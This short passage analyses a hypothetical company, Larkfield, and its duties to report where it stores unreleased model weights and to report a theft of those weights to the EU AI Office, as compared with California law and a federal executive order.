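For Europe, Larkfield tells the AI Office where it stores its unreleased weights and how it protects them. The copy at Cloud B belongs to a model already on sale, so whether Larkfield reports it depends on whether the code counts weights in commercial use but unpublished as "unreleased". The sensible reading is that "unreleased" means not made public, which would include Cloud B's copy.

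If someone then stole the file from Cloud B without hurting anybody, Larkfield would have five days after learning of the theft to report it to the AI Office in Brussels. It would not have to report the theft to the state under the California law or to the federal government under Executive Order 14409.
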